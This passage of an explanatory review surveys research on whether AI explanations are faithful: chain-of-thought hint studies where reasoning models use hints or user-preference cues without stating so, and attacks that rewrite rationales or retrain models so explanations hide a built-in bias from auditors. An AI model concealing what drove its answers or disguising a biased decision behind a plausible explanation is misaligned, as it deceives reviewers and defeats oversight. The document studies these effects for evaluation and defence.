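| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, so the higher rates are not good evidence of a year's progress. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of judge. A keyword search backed by a panel of three other models put the overall rate at 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B at 98.9% instead of 68.3%. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young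 argues that faithfulness measured this way is not an objective property of a model.

Someone who read only the models' final answers would usually not learn about the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this difference suppression, but a simpler reading is that a final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning.

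*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including four that Young had tested. Its cues revealed a user's preference instead of an answer. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue shows whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as the emails themselves, that the model had to infer the preference from.

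The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference; a mention alone did not count. In all 15 models, the reasoning stated such a decision less often for cues from tools than for cues in the message, and less often for raw material than for summaries. The gap between message cues and tool cues ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

To find how often a model tailored its answer without stating so, they multiplied two shares:

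unstated tailoring = (answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those with a stated decision).

If half of all answers follow the cue and the reasoning states the decision to do so in 60% of those, the other 40% are unstated tailoring, which is 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4). This rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues in messages. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. Four of the seven did not improve, since their gap narrowed mostly because unstated tailoring became more common for cues in messages.

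The researchers dropped cases where the model took a firm side without a cue, but an answer can still match a preference by chance. Two automatic judges produced the same main pattern, though their exact rates often differed.

Company statements about newer models can concern how well a model's reasoning predicts its behaviour, but reasoning can do this well and still leave out what influenced that behaviour. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is a good reflection of what the model does next.

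### Text can be incomplete and still useful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete text as unfaithful. Any readable account of a model's computation has to leave most of it out, and the omissions may include the hint.

They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced all of it with three dots. If the answer then changed, the model had been relying on the text. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 72% for the larger models they tried. In many other cases, the model gave the same answer without the text.

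They also generated 128 texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, this chance was close to 0.9 for one small model and below 0.5 for two others. For hints in metadata or visual marks, it barely rose with k in the small models. Generating more texts is little help to a reviewer, who reads only one. If one text in eight mentions the hint, there is about a 0.9 chance that at least one of 16 does, but the reviewer still has only a one in eight chance of seeing it.

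Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given the question x and the reasoning c. Let x_h be the question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If removing the hint but keeping the reasoning written with it gives 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25. The published values average these effects over many questions. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although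 the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

The reasoning in an explain-then-decide system can therefore help cause the decision and still omit information that influenced it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that hidden information can nudge the many small choices a model makes as it writes, such as which consideration to raise next. The result reads like sound reasoning, so a reviewer who looks for a gap in the logic may not find one. Zaman and Srivastava count the indirect effect in the text's favour, but a reviewer who wants to know why the model favoured one answer has less reason to do so.

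*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes a more practical objection. METR expected reasoning to be more revealing when a model can't do the task without writing out the steps. It gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out.

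Among 21,272 texts with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The models still often failed the stricter test of acknowledging that they had used a clue. However, a separate model that saw the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue had been used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. METR used an artificial prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they had often ignored. It acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

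This finding is most reassuring for decisions that take several steps, such as connecting a coded phrase to an account's earlier posts. A model probably doesn't need written steps to label "Immigrants are vermin" as hateful, so its reasoning for a post like that could omit the real basis for the label without reducing the model's accuracy.

### When someone changes the text on purpose

None of the hint experiments is an explanation-manipulation attack. The researchers planted hints to change the models' answers, then checked whether the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning. The researchers did not rewrite the reasoning, and the omissions came from how the models ordinarily write.

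*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes an attack on a person deciding whether to accept a model's prediction. The model is given a task and produces a prediction and an explanation. The attacker leaves the task and the prediction unchanged and replaces the explanation with a more persuasive one. In the case the paper studies, the prediction is wrong and the new explanation makes it look trustworthy. The attacker can vary the form of the argument, the kind of evidence, the tone and the layout, for example by adding statistics and citations in a neutral, expert style.

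They list several ways to do this, including manipulated prompts, malicious fine-tuning (further training of the model) and software that rewrites the text on its way to the screen. These methods differ in how reliably they leave the prediction unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can also change its predictions. A manipulated prompt doesn't change the prediction if it affects only a separate explanation step after the decision, but in an explain-then-decide system it changes the reasoning that leads to the label. Rewriting the finished text leaves the prediction unchanged in both designs. A saved copy of the model's output would expose the rewriting but would not show whether the original explanation was faithful.

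## Has the model's reasoning changed, or only the explanation?

Suppose an attack changes the explanation for the invented post about immigrants, and the classifier still labels the post "hateful". The new highlight doesn't reveal what happened inside the model. There are three possibilities:

- **Display-only change.** The prediction depends on the same words as before. If the highlight moves from "vermin" to "our town", the highlight is simply wrong.
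- **Changed basis.** The label is the same but now depends on different features. If those features don't justify it, the attack has made the model right for the wrong reasons.
- **Hidden fault.** The model depended on the wrong features all along, for example on "immigrants", and the attack hides this by highlighting "vermin".

If the attacker has changed what the model bases its decisions on, a strange explanation can be accurate, because it shows a real fault the attacker created. The explanation is false in the other two cases, where the attacker either changes only the explanation or hides a fault in the model. If only the explanation has changed, the model is still sound, but a model with a hidden fault will keep making bad decisions about other posts.

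### Where each attack falls

| Attack | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes that move a gradient heatmap | Undecided: display-only or changed basis | The scores barely moved, but nobody tested which features the label needed |
| X-Shift on CLIP | Undecided: display-only or changed basis | The heatmap comes from tokens that don't set the label, but on ImageNet the attack also disturbed the embedding that does |
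| Synonym swaps | Undecided: display-only or changed basis | The model reads different words and sometimes becomes less confident |
| Removing an object from a photograph | Undecided, with a changed basis quite likely | The model can no longer use the object, but may never have used it |
| Retraining a model to move its heatmaps | Display-only | Disturbing the same parts of a picture affected the old and new models alike, though the published test covers one network |
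| Retraining to hide a column of a table | Hidden fault, partly undecided | Some models may have switched to other columns |
| Retraining to lower attention on gender words | Hidden fault | The model stayed more accurate than one without access to those words |
| Adding a tax column to the bank's loan model | Hidden fault | Gender keeps its full effect on the score |
| Giving LIME and SHAP different answers | Hidden fault | The biased model still makes nearly all the real decisions |
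| Presenting a fairer rule list as the explanation | Hidden fault | The real model does not change |
| A backdoor that changes the heatmap | Undecided | The mark also changed some labels, so it affects more than the heatmap |
| Rewriting a finished rationale | Display-only, or a hidden fault if the model was already unsound | The edit comes after the decision |
| Changing the prompt of an explain-then-decide system | Undecided | The new reasoning feeds into the label |

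The hidden faults are the clearest cases because the researchers had usually built the bias into the model themselves and knew it was there. In the attacks on inputs, they mostly checked that the label and score did not change, which doesn't show whether the model reached them in the same way.

### What a changed explanation proves

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the undecided cases. On one view, two inputs with the same meaning and the same label should have similar explanations, so a large difference shows that the explanation method is unreliable. Sinha and colleagues drew this conclusion about LIME and integrated gradients from their word-swap attack.

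Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, reply that the model may process the two inputs differently, in which case a faithful explanation would have to change. They argue that an unchanged label is weak evidence that the model's reasoning is unchanged, because with two possible labels even a model that reasoned at random would keep its label half the time. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly attributed their results to the fragility of the network itself.

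To test the idea, Ju and colleagues built a two-part model that let them see the basis for each prediction without an explanation tool. An extractor picks about a fifth of the words in a sentence from a film review, and a classifier predicts the sentiment from those words alone. The researchers then replaced words with synonyms, looking for versions that kept the label but made the extractor pick different words. When they changed a tenth of the words, they found a version that shared no picked words with the original for 31.8% of sentences. When they changed a fifth, the figure was 50.5%. They counted a synonym as the same word, so replacing a picked word with its synonym did not itself count as a change in selection.

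This shows that the basis for a prediction can change while the label stays the same, but it probably overstates how often that happens in ordinary classifiers. The sentences average about 19 words, so the extractor picks only about four, and a review may contain several words that show its sentiment. In a second task, where the extractor picked 40% of the words, more of the selected words stayed the same. The extractor also reads the whole sentence, so it could in principle determine the sentiment itself and pick words that encode its answer for the classifier.

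Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to determine whether unstable explanations come from the model or the explanation tool. They added random noise either to the numbers that represent the words, which pass through the model, or to the model's output probabilities, which only the tool receives. They used LIME and two Shapley methods with three kinds of text classifier. The ranking of the words changed more as the input noise grew but stayed stable when the noise was in the output, so they concluded that the model is probably the main source of the instability.

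That conclusion depends on a detail of the method. The printed formula has one noise term per label. If the software used the same term for every altered copy of a text, it would have shifted and rescaled all the copies' scores together. The ranking could then change very little, even if the tool was fragile.

In the earlier max example, both sides are partly right. Each gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change at its own point, (1, 0.98) or (0.98, 1). Suppose the system labels a post "hateful" whenever max(x₁, x₂) is above 0.5. At either point, setting just one feature to zero leaves the label unchanged. The label changes only if both features drop to 0.5 or less. Either feature is enough on its own, so an explanation that credits only one misleads a reviewer who wants to know why the post got its label.

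The step between the two points changes which feature determines the exact score, but not what the label depends on. The reasons have therefore changed if the reviewer wants an explanation of the score, but not if they want one of the label.

Shapley values are much steadier here because they are based on larger changes. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ adds 1 to the score at the first point if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes after x₂, which averages to 0.51. x₂ gets 0.49. At the second point the two values swap, so the explanation hardly changes.

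A model's written reasoning may stay almost the same even when its answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with matching answers. In one example, Claude listed the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer both times and differed only in what it concluded from them. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the basis for a model's answer is unchanged because its rationale is.

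### A changed representation with the same description

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a vision-language model when an attack fails to change its output. They altered 200 photographs from the COCO collection, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255, to try to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct describe each one as "A coconut." The word "coconut" appeared in the descriptions of 38 photographs, which the researchers call susceptible. They class another 153 as resistant and report that when the attack failed, the model typically gave almost the same description as before.

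The researchers tracked the word "coconut" with the logit lens, a method that converts a model's internal numbers at any layer into a ranking of its vocabulary (152,064 entries for this model). The table shows how much the word's rank changed on average from its rank with the unaltered photographs. The figures for resistant photographs come from a random sample of 50.

| Photographs | Where the picture enters the language part | Last layer |
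|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 5,724 places higher | 3,754 places higher |
| Resistant | 3,619 places higher | 1,580 places lower |

The attack thus altered the model's internal representation of both susceptible and resistant photographs. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language part of the model then amplified the change in the susceptible photographs and suppressed it in the resistant ones. They acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational and comes from one model and one target caption.

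One of their results looks like a measurement error. "Coconut" ranked 3,488th as the next word after "A" for all 200 photographs, with or without the attack. Photographs of birds and trucks should produce at least slightly different rankings, so the measurement may not have used the images. The researchers instead call the fixed rank an architectural constant.

The study is good evidence that a model's output can stay the same while its internal state changes, but it doesn't show that the model had new reasons for its descriptions. A higher rank for "coconut" doesn't mean the model lost the information about the bird or stopped using it. The researchers also didn't measure a heatmap or a written rationale, so this was not an explanation-manipulation attack.

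If the language part had just filled in a typical description, its basis would have changed, and the description would have been right partly by luck. One could test this by replacing the bird in an altered photograph with a cat and checking whether the description changes too.

### The swap test

Checks like this give a practical definition of genuine reasoning. A model reasons from the relevant features if its predictions change accordingly when someone varies those features, and stay the same when someone varies the irrelevant ones. An auditor can apply this definition by testing the model on many inputs, without understanding its internals.

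In the earlier example with two features, x₁ is 1 for an insult, x₂ is 1 for a mention of a group, and the two always have the same value in the data. A swap test separates them by adding one post with an insult but no group mention, and another with a group mention but no insult. The table also includes a model that requires both features and one that accepts either.

| Post | Uses x₁ | Uses x₂ | Requires both, x₁ × x₂ | Accepts either, max(x₁, x₂) |
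|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are vermin" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Lovely weather today" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "My landlord is vermin" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Immigrants run the bakery on our street" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four models agree on the first two posts, but each gives a different pair of answers to the last two. The test also works for the mixed model x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁). This model gives the landlord post a score of 1 − c and the bakery post a score of c, so the scores measure how much it relies on each feature.

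The test shows what a model uses, but whether that is appropriate depends on the platform's policy. The first model suits a rule against all insults, while a rule against dehumanising groups needs the model that requires both features, which correctly clears the post about the landlord.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses the same design for models that control robots. During training, each task T appears with its own irrelevant visual cue Z, in the pairs (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B). The test swaps the cues, giving (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A). The shortcut rate is the share of these swapped trials in which the robot attempts the task paired with the cue in training instead of the one it was told to do. This separates shortcut failures from trials in which the robot does neither task, which fail for some other reason.

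It is hard to change one feature of real text and nothing else. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone is not enough to show gender bias.

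Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a control edit, a harmless rewording that changes about as much text as the swap. They used such edits to recheck an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. With these controls, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about 6 at the usual 5% threshold. The method can still detect real bias, since it found a clear effect of gender when models predicted people's occupations from their biographies.

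For the invented post, a tester could replace "immigrants" with "bankers" and compare the effect with that of replacing "town" with "city". Scores are more informative than labels, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 can be a real effect even if the label stays the same. The direction of the changes also matters. If swapping genders always made the advice worse for women, that would be bias even if paraphrasing changed just as many answers.

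### Deletion tests and their artefacts

A swap test needs a guess about which features to vary. A deletion test, like the one that Zhao and colleagues used on CLIP heatmaps, takes its guess from the explanation and removes the highest-ranked features. Ju and colleagues give a common way to score the resulting fall in the model's confidence:

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σ [p(ŷ | xᵢ) − p(ŷ | x̃ᵢ)].

Here, xᵢ is one of N items, x̃ᵢ is the same item without its top k% of features, and p(ŷ) is the probability of the original label. If removing "vermin" from a post lowers that probability from 0.94 to 0.30, the post contributes 0.64 to the sum. A high average suggests that the model used the features the explanation ranked highest.

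The result depends heavily on how the tester removes a word. Ju and colleagues compared three explanation methods on film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the effect, Marg replaces it with likely alternatives, and HEDGE blanks out the other words. Higher scores are better:

| Explanation method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words | Test blanks unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
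| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each explanation method scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. A supplier could therefore pick the test that makes its explanations look most faithful.

Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows that randomly placed masks can change an image classifier's label even when most of the picture is still visible. The model may then be reacting to the picture's odd appearance rather than to the loss of important pixels.

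The opposite error occurs when features can substitute for one another. In the max example with a threshold, deleting either feature alone leaves the label unchanged, so a tester who deletes one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Insertion tests, which add the highest-ranked pixels first, have a weakness too. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, wrote software that searches for the ranking with the best insertion score. On ImageNet pictures, its rankings scored 0.73 and 0.85 for two networks, while the best established methods scored 0.49 and 0.57, but its heatmaps were fragmented and noisy.

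Zhang and McMillan then switched off the internal units that had supported each network's original prediction. Their optimised rankings kept about 80% of their insertion score, compared with 36% to 46% for the other methods they list. The networks had apparently reached the same label through different internal features. The same kind of search also made networks assign a chosen label to pictures that started out completely black, with success rates of 93% to 100%.

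This supports Ju and colleagues' argument, because the same label can come from a different computation, so a good insertion score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. But Zhang and McMillan's measure only ranks explanation methods and sets no threshold for when a difference inside the network counts as a different reason.

Heo and colleagues' evidence that only the explanation changed avoids some of these problems. They gave the original and retrained models the same altered pictures, so any odd appearance should have affected both models similarly.

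### Shortcuts without an attacker

Models are often right for the wrong reasons even when nobody has attacked them. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how investigators found that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing the person's face.

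*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar fault in an image classifier. The classifier recognised horses well on a standard collection, but its heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting off the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the output of a neural network trained for the same task.

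The researchers suspected the fault from the heatmap and confirmed it with the intervention. A supplier could have hidden the fault by retraining the classifier so that the heatmap highlighted the horse, but testing it on the Ferrari image would still have exposed the shortcut. Even without an attack, people can miss faults when they inspect heatmaps. The neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding around the pictures, and the researchers overlooked this when they checked heatmaps by hand. They noticed it only after their software had sorted the heatmaps into groups.

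*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a large test of this kind for models that decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by noticing that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The same shortcut fails when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge. The training data rewarded the shortcut, because 2,158 examples fit it and only 261 contradicted it.

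The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer for half of them. Four models that did well on the standard test were nearly always right when the shortcuts worked. When the shortcuts failed, the models' accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the best-known of the four, got 39% of the pairs right in one category of word overlap, but none of the pairs that swapped subject and object.

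Removing part of the input can reveal shortcuts too. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text. When they deleted the question, the model still picked the same answer 64% of the time. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a more recent result by Chi and colleagues, in which vision-language models did better than chance on questions about diagrams they were not given.

Explanation tools may fail to reveal a shortcut even when nobody has tampered with them. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with the same design on pictures of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many red squares are to the left of the blue circle?" One model's training pictures also had red squares in other places, so it had to check their positions. The other model could count all the red squares because its pictures had none elsewhere.

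The model that learned the shortcut was right 100% of the time on pictures like those in its training data, but only 49% of the time on pictures with extra matching shapes in the wrong places. Its accuracy fell to 8% on one type of question that involved two reference shapes.

Belsare and colleagues then applied standard explanation tools to both models. MultiViz put about 44% of its heatmap's weight on the relevant shapes for each model, so its heatmaps did not distinguish the two. MultiSHAP put 69% on those shapes for the model with the shortcut and 62% for the sound one, so a reviewer who trusted its heatmaps would have preferred the wrong model.

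## How people judge AI advice when the explanation is misleading

Suppose the classifier correctly labels the invented post about immigrants "hateful", but an attacker has altered the explanation on the reviewer's screen. This could do harm in four ways:

- The reviewer overturns a correct decision. If the highlight falls on "our town", the label looks like a mistake and the post goes back up.
- The reviewer accepts the decision and learns a false rule. A highlight on "immigrants" may teach a new moderator that any mention of immigrants is a warning sign.
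- The reviewer loses trust in a sound model. After a few odd highlights, they may stop taking its labels seriously.
- The reviewer trusts an unsound model because the explanation hides its fault.

Researchers have tested all four, though mostly on students, doctors and online workers instead of moderators. They usually wrote or selected the misleading explanations themselves instead of altering pictures or retraining models. A reviewer sees only the screen and can't tell how an explanation became wrong, so this difference matters less than it might seem.

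### What might fool a novice or an expert

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) sorts attacks by what they change and by how much the person checking the model knows. In one scenario, the label is correct but the explanation differs from the one a person would give. Being given the wrong reason may lead a loan applicant to fix the wrong problem after a refusal, or a doctor to choose the wrong treatment after a diagnosis.

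Which attacks could work depends on the user's expertise:

- Any attack could fool a user with no expertise.
- With a moderately skilled user, the explanation has to fit either the label or what the user can see. Someone who can't diagnose skin cancer still expects the highlight to fall on the dark spot.
- An expert would notice a plainly wrong label or explanation, so the attacker has to rely on ambiguity. If a picture contains two objects, for example, the heatmap might highlight the less important one.

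In the invented post, a highlight on "drive them out" instead of "vermin" would be ambiguous in this sense. An experienced moderator could accept either highlight as a reason for the label, but would probably question one on "our town".

Vadillo and colleagues did not test their framework on people. Their claim about experts is partly true by definition, because they define a highly expert user as someone who will notice such errors. A real expert who is tired or in a hurry may still miss them. They also list large-scale content filtering among the tasks where people can't check every prediction.

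### Correct advice with a wrong explanation

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test in *Don't Be Fooled*. They could identify only three earlier studies of correct advice with incorrect explanations. They asked 160 adults in the United States to classify photographs of buildings by architectural style, as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six photographs alone, then twelve with one of four kinds of help, and then six more alone.

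GPT-4o supplied the advice, and the researchers made sure it was always correct. The wrong explanations mentioned features visible in the photograph but gave the characteristics of a different style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded their answers. Each group had 40 people.

| Help with the twelve photographs | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
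|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Because the advice was always correct, every mistake in the last three groups meant that a participant had rejected it. Participants rejected the advice 14.0% of the time with wrong explanations, 7.5% with correct ones and 12.1% with none. The difference between wrong and correct explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between wrong explanations and none was not. The wrong explanations mostly deprived people of the help a correct explanation would have given.

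The evidence that participants learned a false rule is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. In the final test, the group given wrong explanations scored 9 points lower than the group given correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085), and the researchers acknowledge that their hypothesis was not supported.

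They also point to the drop in accuracy once the help ended, but some drop was almost inevitable because these participants had been relying on advice that was never wrong. Compared with the group that never had help, accuracy fell by an extra 13.1 points after wrong explanations and 12.9 points after advice alone.

The descriptions of the styles are better evidence. People who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower, by about 8 points, than people who had seen only the advice. Some of them had apparently chosen the right style for the wrong reason, and Spitzer and colleagues compare them to Clever Hans. However, the group that saw wrong explanations did not score significantly lower than people who had no help.

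Participants' trust in AI was about the same with wrong explanations (47%) as with correct ones (49%). They were novices in a 15-minute session, so they may not have known enough to notice the errors.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect in *Explanations considered harmful*. They had 22 master's students in artificial intelligence solve 19 logic puzzles with help from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot answered 13 puzzles correctly but gave a misleading explanation for six of these. In one puzzle, students had to remove the word that didn't belong. The chatbot correctly removed "flowers", but explained that the remaining words were colours, when the real reason was that they were all names of flowers.

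The students were much more accurate when correct advice came with a correct explanation than with a misleading one. A randomly chosen score from the puzzles with correct explanations would be higher than one from the puzzles with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. The students' confidence did not differ significantly between the two sets, and Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the students didn't realise the explanations were misleading.

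That conclusion is only partly convincing. Because the advice was correct, students who answered wrongly must have departed from it. Some may have distrusted the explanation, while others may have followed its logic to a different answer, and the study can't distinguish between the two. Each puzzle also seems to have come with only one kind of explanation, so the puzzles with misleading explanations may have happened to be harder.

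*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested people closer to professional reviewers: 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with AI advice alone and 20 each with advice plus a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The advice was correct 70% of the time. The researchers used the explanations their model produced, without planting errors, and three radiologists rated how medically correct they were. These ratings don't measure whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

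When the AI's advice on an X-ray was correct but its explanation was rated in the lower half, participants were 6.6 percentage points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, and 5.7 points more accurate with text alone than with the two together. The text made them more likely to agree with the AI but didn't help them read the X-ray, so it was an advantage only because the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a heatmap.

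The harm from a poor explanation may therefore depend on its format. A poor heatmap seems more likely to make a reviewer reject a correct decision, while a poor text explanation may leave the decision in place with a false reason for it. The differences are modest, and the p-values are not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

The format of the explanation also affected trust. Participants thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier made the predictions for both.

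### Do people notice flawed reasoning?

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 online workers in the United States to check a model's reasoning. Each person saw one picture with a short description of an everyday situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for it. GPT-4 had written sound reasoning for both correct and incorrect verdicts, and the researchers then made versions with a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority human judgement in the dataset.

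Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, correct verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, correct verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
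| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

When the verdict was correct, nearly half of the participants missed a contradiction or an invented detail, and more than two-thirds failed to notice a missing step. Participants were told in the question to look for errors, so a reviewer who gets no such prompt would probably miss more.

Park and colleagues conclude that people examine reasoning less carefully when they agree with the outcome. The table supports a slightly different reading. When the verdict was wrong, 27% of participants reported an error in sound reasoning, compared with 4% when it was correct. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 51% for contradictions with a correct verdict and 55% with a wrong one, 47% and 51% for invented details, and 27% and 21% for missing steps. This crude correction suggests that a wrong verdict made people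 more suspicious of all reasoning without making them much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

Flawed reasoning also lowered trust in the model when its verdict was correct. The average rating fell from 4.45 to between 3.02 and 3.72, depending on the flaw. Trust had barely changed in the architecture study, perhaps because people can spot a contradiction about an everyday situation more easily than a mistake about Art Deco.

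Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error from 38% to 31% for correct verdicts and from 62% to 52% for wrong ones, while trust stayed about the same. These averages appear to include both sound and flawed reasoning, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Cautious wording made little difference.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Fan and colleagues describe an attack that leaves a prediction unchanged but makes its explanation more persuasive. To test it, they gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were correct and had valid explanations, while 30 were wrong and had explanations designed to persuade. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on. They cited the explanation in about 65% of cases.

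| What trust rested on | Correct answers | Wrong answers with persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones, and the small difference was not statistically significant. But all the manipulated cases had wrong predictions, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when a correct prediction comes with a false reason.

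People who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers about as much as people who relied on the explanation (4.47 and 4.53). The gap in the second row comes mainly from the knowledge group's greater trust in correct answers. The two rows are not a clean comparison, because participants chose the basis for their trust after seeing the answer.

Wrong answers to easy questions scored 3.69 for trust, compared with 4.98 for correct ones. For hard questions, wrong answers scored slightly higher than correct ones. People also trusted wrong answers more than correct ones in biology, medicine and health (5.10 and 4.76), but trusted wrong answers less in mathematics and logic (3.95 and 4.98).

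People with bachelor's or master's degrees distinguished the two kinds of answer better than people with less formal education. Fan and colleagues recruited participants from a university and an online work platform, so the results don't show how trained professionals would respond in their own fields.

In a study of misinformation, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did (*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*).

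### Trust in a biased model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether an explanation can make an unsound model look trustworthy. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether releasing them on bail would be risky. The students most wanted it to consider prior jail time and failures to appear in court, and to ignore race and gender.

The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three substitute rule lists. Each list agreed with at least 97% of the model's decisions. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

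| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| A list with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 10% |
| A list with none of these | 70% |
| A list with only the two wanted facts | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% is probably one person, but the increase to 88% is too large to dismiss as chance. The students also knew that the lists showed correlations, not causes, because the researchers had told them. In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different views of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

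This result limits what Vadillo and colleagues say about experts. The law students knew that race was an unacceptable reason, and they rejected the model when they saw race on the list. But they couldn't use their legal knowledge to work out whether the model used race if the list left it out.

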